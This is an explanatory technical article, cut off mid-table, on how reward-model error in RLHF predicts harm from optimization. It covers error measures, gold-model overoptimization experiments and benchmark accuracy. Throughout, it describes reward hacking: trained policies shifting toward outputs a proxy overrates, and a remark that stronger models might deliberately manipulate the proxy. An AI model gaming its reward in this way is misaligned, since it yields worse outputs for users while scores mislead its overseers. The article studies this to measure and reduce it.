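# Which measure of reward-model error predicts the harm from optimizing against it

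## What a reward model is and how its error can be measured

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. AI developers use reward models to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model generalizes from their choices, and training then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it within what developers now call post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that human raters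 preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF to one with 175 billion that had no comparable training (cited in Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

A reward model's score only approximates what people want. A language model trained on it can drift into reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers intended. Past some point, more training may raise the score while real quality falls, a stage that researchers have measured and call overoptimization. Every reward model has errors, but some ruin the trained model and others hardly matter. Several measures of error might distinguish the two, but they can give very different results for the same reward model.

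### Fitting scores to comparisons

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that already follows instructions. The true reward $r(x,y)$ is the score that the designers care about but usually cannot observe. Training instead uses a reward model $\hat r(x,y)$, whose output is called the proxy reward.

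The data for a reward model are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person chose over the other. The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_1)} + e^{\hat r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

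If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that each is equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 higher has about a 95% chance. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - \hat r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$. A pair adds almost nothing to this loss when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and adds roughly the difference in scores when it scores much lower.

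Developers build a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Lambert notes that most train it for a single pass over the data because more passes overfit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which documents the training of a family of reasoning models, reports starting its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, and getting better results from one pass than from longer schedules.

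The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no probability. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and anyone subtracting true reward from proxy reward must first put the two on a common scale. The comparisons also cover only responses that some existing policy tends to produce, so the score for any other response is an extrapolation.

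### Optimizing against the score

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model and involves no training. One samples $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising $n$ optimizes harder against the reward model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the selected response, assuming that no two responses tie. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single reference sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns $y$ with probability $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$.

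Policy gradient methods change the policy itself. They sample responses from the current policy, score them, and adjust the model's parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more probable; PPO, RLOO and GRPO are variants. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that the quantity to maximize is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

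The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small $\beta$ allows harder optimization.

This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective gives $\hat J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes exactly when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. So the optimum is the reference probability times an exponential in the score. Physicists know the form as the Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its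 passage through control theory, where Todorov and Kappen derived it in the 2000s, to research on language models, which largely rediscovered it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned the formula round, writing the reward in terms of the optimal policy, and built a widely used training method on it.

Real training only approaches this optimum, because it runs for a finite number of steps and uses the same parameters for every prompt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls the exponential form a simplifying assumption. It is still the best available guide to how optimization changes a model's outputs.

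### Four measures of the same error

The signed error on one response is $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)$, which is positive if the reward model overrates the response and negative if it underrates it. The measures below differ in which responses they count and how heavily they weight each one.

Average error takes the mean over a fixed distribution, usually that of the test data or the reference policy:

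$$E_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,|e(x,y)|\,\big].$$

Theorists often square the error instead. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use the mean squared error under the reference policy. They call it "arguably the most common formulation of reward mismatch" but concede that it may not be the tightest. A related measure is ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Reward-model benchmarks mostly report ranking accuracy, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, and they compute it on fixed sets of responses that may differ greatly from those the policy writes during training.

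On-policy error is the mean over responses from the policy being trained:

$$E_{\text{on}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(x,y)].$$

Before optimization, when the policy is still the reference policy, this measure is the signed version of average error, but its value can be very different afterward.

Worst-case error is the largest gap for any response, however improbable, $E_{\max} = \max_y |e(x,y)|$. It limits the damage for every possible policy, but it is very hard to keep small because a single nonsensical string with a wildly wrong score makes it large.

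Distributionally robust error sits between the average and the worst case. It is the largest mean error that any policy could have while staying within a distance $\rho$ of the reference policy:

$$E_{\text{rob}}(\rho) = \max_{\pi:\ D(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,|e(x,y)|\,\big],$$

where $D$ may be the KL divergence or a similar measure. Sets of this shape, holding every distribution within a given radius of a reference, are standard in operations research, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) develops their theory. At $\rho = 0$ the formula returns average error; with no limit on $\rho$ it returns worst-case error over everything the reference policy could ever produce.

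For the KL divergence, *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) gives an equivalent formula that uses only the reference distribution and so avoids a search over policies: the minimum over $\alpha \ge 0$ of $\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{|e|/\alpha}] + \alpha\rho$. Estimating this from a modest sample can be unreliable, because the exponential gives enormous weight to large, rare errors, which the sample may not contain. A related approach puts the uncertainty on the rewards instead of the responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lowers each score according to how uncertain it is, and Wang and colleagues consider every reward function within a set distance of the learned one.

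### The gap is the error on the policy's own outputs

On-policy error has a special standing among these measures, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Let $J(\pi)$ be the same penalized objective as $\hat J(\pi)$ with the true reward in place of the proxy. Both contain the same KL penalty, so it cancels, and

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(x,y)].$$

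Tang, Chen and He (2026) start their analysis from this identity in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. It holds for any policy, however it was obtained. The amount by which the proxy reward overrates a policy is exactly the mean signed error on that policy's own outputs.

The identity concerns a gap, and a gap need not be harm. A reward model that adds 5 to every score has an on-policy error of 5 and trains exactly the same policy as a perfect one. Applying the identity to the trained policy and to the reference policy, and subtracting, removes such offsets:

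$$\text{gain in true reward} = \text{gain in proxy reward} - \big(E_{\text{on}}(\pi) - E_{\text{on}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Training lowers the true reward when the mean error grows by more than the proxy reward does. A similar argument bounds regret, which is how much less true reward the policy trained on the proxy earns than the best attainable policy. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$ and $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$, then $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le E_{\text{on}}(\hat\pi) - E_{\text{on}}(\pi^*)$. The loss comes from the reward model scoring the trained policy's outputs too high or the best policy's outputs too low.

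The trouble is timing. Before training, nobody has the trained policy's outputs to measure. A review of the field from a statistical standpoint, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes the general point that good prediction on the data distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that optimization produces. The closed form of the optimum makes it precise:

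$$E_{\text{on}}(\pi_\beta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(x,y)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}.$$

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a prediction problem with exponential weights, which ordinary prediction error does not use. Overrating a response raises both its error and its weight, so optimization shifts toward responses the reward model overrates and away from those it underrates.

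Average error can still yield a guarantee if we also know how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The measure of distance here is the chi-squared divergence, which is the mean of the squared ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference policy, minus one. It gives large probability ratios more weight than the KL divergence does. Tang and colleagues prove that the gap between proxy and true objective is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution. For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues derive a bound on regret with a term that grows as $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error, and construct cases in which the regret grows at that rate.

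### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response A is ordinary, B is good, and C is rare and worthless. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C the highest score.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

This reward model is very good by the usual standards. Its average error is $0.0001 \times 1 = 0.0001$. Its ranking accuracy is about 99.9%, measured on pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, with identical pairs discarded. Nearly all the remaining pairs consist of A and B, which the reward model orders correctly. The reference policy earns a true reward of 0.53.

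In the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, dividing by the common factor $e^{0.5/\beta}$ leaves unnormalized weights of $0.8999$ for A, $0.1\,e^{0.3/\beta}$ for B and $0.0001\,e^{0.5/\beta}$ for C. At $\beta = 0.1$ these are 0.90, 2.01 and 0.015, so most of the probability goes to B. At $\beta = 0.02$ most of it goes to C, whose weight is 7.2 million, compared with about 327,000 for B.

| | Reference | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
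|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.100 | 0.687 | 0.929 | 0.043 |
| Probability of C | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.957 |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.530 | 0.709 | 0.804 | 0.991 |
| Mean true reward | 0.530 | 0.704 | 0.753 | 0.035 |
| On-policy error | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.957 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Robust error at that KL divergence | 0.0001 | 0.157 | 0.318 | 0.965 |
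| Chi-squared bound on the gap | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.059 | 0.957 |

The same reward model, with the same average error, can therefore be harmless or ruinous depending on how hard someone optimizes against it. Average error is 0.0001 and worst-case error is 1 in every column, because neither depends on the trained policy. Worst-case error is thus as alarming at $\beta = 0.1$, where training only helps, as at $\beta = 0.02$. On-policy error after optimization necessarily tracks the gap exactly.

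Even on-policy error can rise when optimization helps. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 increases the on-policy error tenfold but still raises the true reward, because the policy gains more by shifting from A to B than it loses by shifting toward C. The true reward peaks at about 0.76, near $\beta = 0.06$. Below about $\beta = 0.032$, the trained policy is worse than the initial policy, even though the proxy reward rises throughout.

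The last two rows show what could be predicted from a forecast of how far the policy will move. Robust error is far too pessimistic for mild optimization. Within a KL divergence of 1.0, some policy could put 16% of its probability on C, but the actual optimum moves almost entirely toward B. The chi-squared bound is closer, and at $\beta = 0.02$ it is almost exact. This is partly luck, because such a bound is tightest when all the error is on a single response that receives nearly all the probability, as it is here.

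Best-of-n behaves the same way. C has the highest score, so best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9999^n$. For $n = 100$, this probability is about 1% and the true reward is 0.79, higher than at any KL-penalized optimum in this example. For $n = 10{,}000$, the probability is 63% and the true reward falls to 0.29. Ignoring constants, the term that grows with $n$ in Huang and colleagues' bound is 0.1 for $n = 100$ and 1 for $n = 10{,}000$, while the actual on-policy errors are 0.01 and 0.63.

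KL divergence alone does not settle the outcome either. Best-of-100 lies at a KL divergence of about 2.3 from the reference policy, the same as the optimum at $\beta = 0.05$, yet C is five times rarer in its output. (The expression $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which many papers use for the KL divergence of best-of-n, would give 3.6; Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.)

Now suppose the error is reversed, so that C has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Average error is still 0.0001, worst-case error is still 1, and ranking accuracy is still 99.9%, since the reward model gets the same pairs wrong. But optimization at $\beta = 0.02$ now settles on B, which has a true reward of 0.80. The policy misses a rare excellent response and falls only 0.2 short of the best attainable reward. None of the three measures can distinguish this reward model from the earlier one, which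 caused a collapse, because they all ignore the direction of the error.

### Why labels collected beforehand miss the error

Checking the reward model against human judgment before training may not catch the problem. In the example, a team that labels 1,000 samples from the reference policy has a 90% chance of never seeing C.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a very similar case with one good output and $K$ bad ones. The base model produces the bad outputs with a small total probability $\epsilon$, and the judge overrates them. The judge's mean squared error under the base model is proportional to $\epsilon$, so the judge looks well calibrated, but the optimized policy concentrates on the bad outputs as optimization pressure grows. With $K = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, their theorem implies that even after 700,000 labels on base-model samples, there is a 95% probability that enough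 bad outputs remain uncorrected for hard optimization to exploit. About 1,500 labels would be enough if the samples came from what they call the envelope, a distribution that favours outputs an optimized policy might plausibly produce.

The contrast depends partly on the harsh assumption that each label corrects only its own output. A real reward model generalizes from its labels, so the true ratio is probably smaller. The envelope also requires the true reward to lie within a known distance of the judge's score, which, according to the paper, typically cannot be verified. Still, the effect also appeared outside the stylized model, in experiments on drafting clinical notes and in a controlled test of sycophancy. Correcting the judge with base-model samples left the reward hacking in place, while correcting it with envelope samples reduced it.

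The usual defence is to measure on-policy error repeatedly during training. Developers train the policy for a while, collect fresh human comparisons on its current outputs, refit the reward model, and train again. Each round measures the quantity in the identity directly, but requires another batch of human labels and another training run.

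## How harm from optimization is measured: the gold reward model experiments

Measuring on-policy error with human judgments requires new judgments at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any response without new human judgments, they could track the "true" reward as it rose and then fell. Many later experiments use the same design, including tests of reward-model ensembles.

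### A reward model in place of the human

The stand-in for the human, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project of Ouyang and colleagues. The proxies had the same GPT-3 architecture and between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses to a prompt, always labeling the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They held out 10% of the comparisons to compute each proxy's validation loss, which is its average prediction error on comparisons it has not trained on. They optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters (6 billion in some runs) against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty's effect.

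Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the initial policy had a mean of zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. Harm here means a fall in the mean gold score as optimization continues. It is mild if the score only declines from its peak, and severe if the score ends below zero, where the policy is worse than before training. The mean proxy and gold scores both start at zero, so the gap between them shows how much on-policy error has grown since optimization began.

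One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a rambling description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the clean curves appear only when scores are averaged over many prompts.

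### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The curves plot gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For best-of-n there is a formula for the KL divergence, and it follows from looking at ranks instead of responses. Let $u$ be the share of reference responses that the proxy scores below a given response. For a single sample from the reference policy, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n keeps the largest of $n$ such values. All $n$ fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the largest has density $n u^{n-1}$, compared with a density of 1 under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of that ratio:

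$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad \text{since } \mathbb{E}[\log u] = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = -\frac{1}{n}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Best-of-1,000 is about 5.9 nats from the reference policy, and each doubling of $n$ adds about 0.7 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in summarization and similar tasks, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats.

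The derivation assumes that no response is sampled twice. Otherwise the formula is only an upper bound, and Beirami and colleagues showed that it exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, that is 0.02 nats. The assumption usually holds for long answers but not for one-word answers. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

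### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each method:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

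The rows below the formulas follow by calculus. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but it is the distance at which that maximum occurs.) Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients of the curve, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the initial slope, the gold score gained per unit of distance at the start. For reinforcement learning, it is the gold score at $d = 1$. In both formulas, $\beta$ sets how fast the returns shrink and turn negative. Halving $\beta$ for best-of-n doubles the peak score and moves the peak to four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve is even more sensitive to $\beta$, because the distance to its peak grows exponentially with $\alpha/\beta$.

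There is a reason why gains should go with the square root of the KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $t > 0$, a standard inequality then limits the gain of a policy at KL divergence $K$ to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ gives

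$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Even with a perfect reward model, the gold reward grows at most linearly in $d$, and the $\beta$ terms describe how a real proxy falls short of a perfect one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, and they held. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They picked it over several alternatives because it fitted and extrapolated best, but it cannot be right near $d = 0$, where it implies an infinite slope.

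The rise and fall is well supported, but later work on DPO-type methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, also leaves open the choice between $d^2$ and $d\log d$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The logarithmic formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the same family as the best-of-n curve, fit about as well as the logarithmic one.

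Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients in terms of two kinds of error. The first is independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score. Optimizing against a proxy with only this error selects partly for noise, but the gold score never falls. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, half of any rise in proxy score is a rise in gold score. They think this error shows up in $\alpha$, as the gap between the proxy's slope and the gold score's. The second kind occurs on responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, and they attribute $\beta$, which accounts for the fall in gold score, mostly to this kind. For example, if longer answers are better in its training data, a proxy might learn to reward length and keep doing so far beyond the point where it helps. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

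As KL divergence increased, reinforcement learning gained and lost gold score more slowly than best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Many changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting either score, so no single KL distance is safe in every setting. OpenAI mentions 10 nats, but in a small-model experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the gold score dropped below zero only beyond about 200.

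### What changes the coefficients

With 90,000 training comparisons and a fixed policy size, optimizing against larger proxies did less damage. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size and only $\beta$ changed. With both methods, $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. One can therefore predict the peak for an untested proxy size, at least within the same family of models.

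More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law relating the coefficients to the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave the same gold score as training on them once, while training once on 8,000 comparisons improved it substantially.

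Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing law four years later. Their argument is that $M$ comparisons mention at most $2M$ responses, and everything else looks average to the learner. The best it can do is pick the top of those $2M$, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Adding the limit from the KL divergence gives

$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

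where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Doubling the data therefore supports only about 0.7 nats of further optimization.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses with the exponential formula, without training a policy. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

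In their theory, an ideal proxy would score each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing against such a proxy does not cause overoptimization, because on average the proxy does not overrate any policy. Limited data therefore lowers the gold score only if the proxy also gives high scores to responses about which the data provide little information.

Another way to change the data is to collect it in rounds. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds with a fresh reward model each time adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 million and a policy of 410 million. Fresh rounds prevented the collapse, though the gains shrank after the third. Restarting the policy from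 the reference each time and training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. The distances do not add up under that procedure, so the result supports collecting fresh data more than the formula.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a different pattern with newer Qwen3 models writing stories. Its reward models are language models that compare two responses and pick the better one, and the policy trains on those choices with a form of DPO that keeps sampling new pairs. With reward models that reason before choosing, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step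 130 and a 4-billion one at around step 320. Smaller policies were still near their best when training ended at around step 460. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the second paper counted training steps rather than KL divergence, and a larger policy may have moved further per step.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty thus worked like stopping early, and it widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Raychev and colleagues found that lowering the corresponding coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a rating. By their smoothed estimates, the policy had moved less than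 one nat when the rating peaked, even with the weakest penalty. Those runs were probably still in the range where the gold score rises with KL divergence, and a strong penalty there only holds back improvement.

### Whether validation loss predicted the harm

Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with equal validation loss to be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data. They compared each proxy's loss with the gold score after best-of-1,000 and reported "some weak evidence" for this, but did not relate the loss directly to $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Validation loss is an average over a fixed distribution, so the result gives some support to average error as a predictor of harm. However, the conditions were very favourable because all the proxies shared an architecture, a data source and a training method, and best-of-1,000 applies only about 6 nats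 of optimization pressure.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) is consistent with these results. It used a gold model based on Llama3-8B and a proxy based on TinyLlama. PPO began to overoptimize sooner when the proxy was less accurate because it had been trained on a smaller dataset. The prompts also differed, so accuracy may not be the only cause.

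The relation did not hold when Raychev and colleagues varied the training method. They compared reward models that reason first, trained by reinforcement learning, with models that state a verdict immediately, trained on labelled examples. At every size, the reasoning models agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter gold model on held-out stories. Yet policies trained on them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, and in five of those the difference exceeded sampling error. Even within one training run, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Average error therefore seems able to rank proxies made by the same method but unreliable across methods, which is a problem for the benchmarks researchers have since built to predict these curves.

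### What the gold score leaves out

A gold reward model is itself a proxy for people. Its place in the experiment splits the proxy's full error in two:

$$\text{proxy} - \text{human} = (\text{proxy} - \text{gold}) + (\text{gold} - \text{human}).$$

The experiments measure only the first bracket. The second, the gold model's own error, enters the proxy's training labels, and when optimization exploits it, the gold score goes up. In the riddle, for example, the answer selected at $n = 30{,}000$ was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models correlate substantially with one another, and that even human labels can differ from what people intend. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same responses, real quality peaks before the gold score does.

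Raychev and colleagues checked for this in their own results. Their gold model gives a verdict without reasoning first, as did the reward models that came out ahead, and all of them come from the Qwen3 family. They used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best outputs from the two kinds of training, and it chose the apparent winner in 42 of 80 cases, barely above chance. So the ranking may partly reflect preferences the gold model shares with those reward models. The reversal is also weaker evidence against validation accuracy, since it depends on the same gold model.

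The gold model cannot detect another kind of damage, repetition across prompts, because it compares two stories for a single prompt at a time. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line, which anyone reading a batch of them would notice at once.

Averages also hide rare disasters. If one response in 10,000 scores ten standard deviations below the rest, the mean gold score drops by only 0.001 standard deviations, far too little to see on these curves. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, even in rounds where the means had come close together. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the error has heavy tails, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no real gain, even under a KL penalty.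 Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

Human ratings can replace the gold model if the optimization is slight enough to simulate by reweighting responses that people have already rated. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) does this with 1,600 rated summaries. It gives slightly more weight to those that an open reward model scores highly and forecasts the change in human rating. Adding a second-order term to allow for curvature cut the forecast's average error by 27%. The method avoids errors that a gold model would share with the proxy, but such small shifts stay close to the reference policy, where overoptimization has barely begun.

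## Ranking accuracy on a fixed test set

Few developers can run a gold-model experiment for every reward model they consider, so most look up each model's ranking accuracy on a public benchmark. The first and most widely used is RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of prompts with one better and one worse response. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well accuracy on RewardBench predicts harm.

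### Ninety pairs of proxy and gold

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same set of roughly 105,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they flipped a different share of the labels, marking the worse response as better. Any of the ten can serve as the gold model and any other as the proxy, which gives 90 pairs from only ten optimized policies.

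They optimized each policy on the 2,733 distinct RewardBench prompts in two ways. One was best-of-1,280, which lies about 6.2 nats from the reference policy. The other was PPO without a KL penalty. Their measure of harm is the normalised drop ratio. If $G(\pi)$ is a policy's mean gold score, $\hat\pi$ the policy optimized against the proxy and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized against the gold model with the same settings, then

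$$\text{NDR} = \frac{G(\hat\pi) - G(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{G(\pi^*) - G(\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Despite its name, the ratio is the share of the attainable gain that optimizing against the proxy achieves, so higher is better. A value of 1 means no harm, 0 means optimization achieved nothing, and a negative value means it made the policy worse. (The paper's explanation of the formula swaps the two policies.)

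Accuracy predicted this ratio moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues also ranked the policies from the nine proxies and divided one by the rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy. The average over the gold models was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, where always picking the best policy would give 1 and picking at random would give 0.31. Choosing by accuracy therefore does well above chance but often misses the best reward model. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy also led to quite different ratios.

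These correlations are less precise than they look, because the 90 pairs are built from ten models and so are not independent. In a later experiment on the KL penalty, the Spearman correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.484, though this setting nominally used the same reward models as the main experiment.

### Changing the test set

If accuracy on the standard pairs is a mediocre predictor, better pairs might help. An obvious idea is to test the reward model on responses from the model that it will be used to optimize. This did not reliably help:

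| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own mixture | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B, the model to be optimized | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

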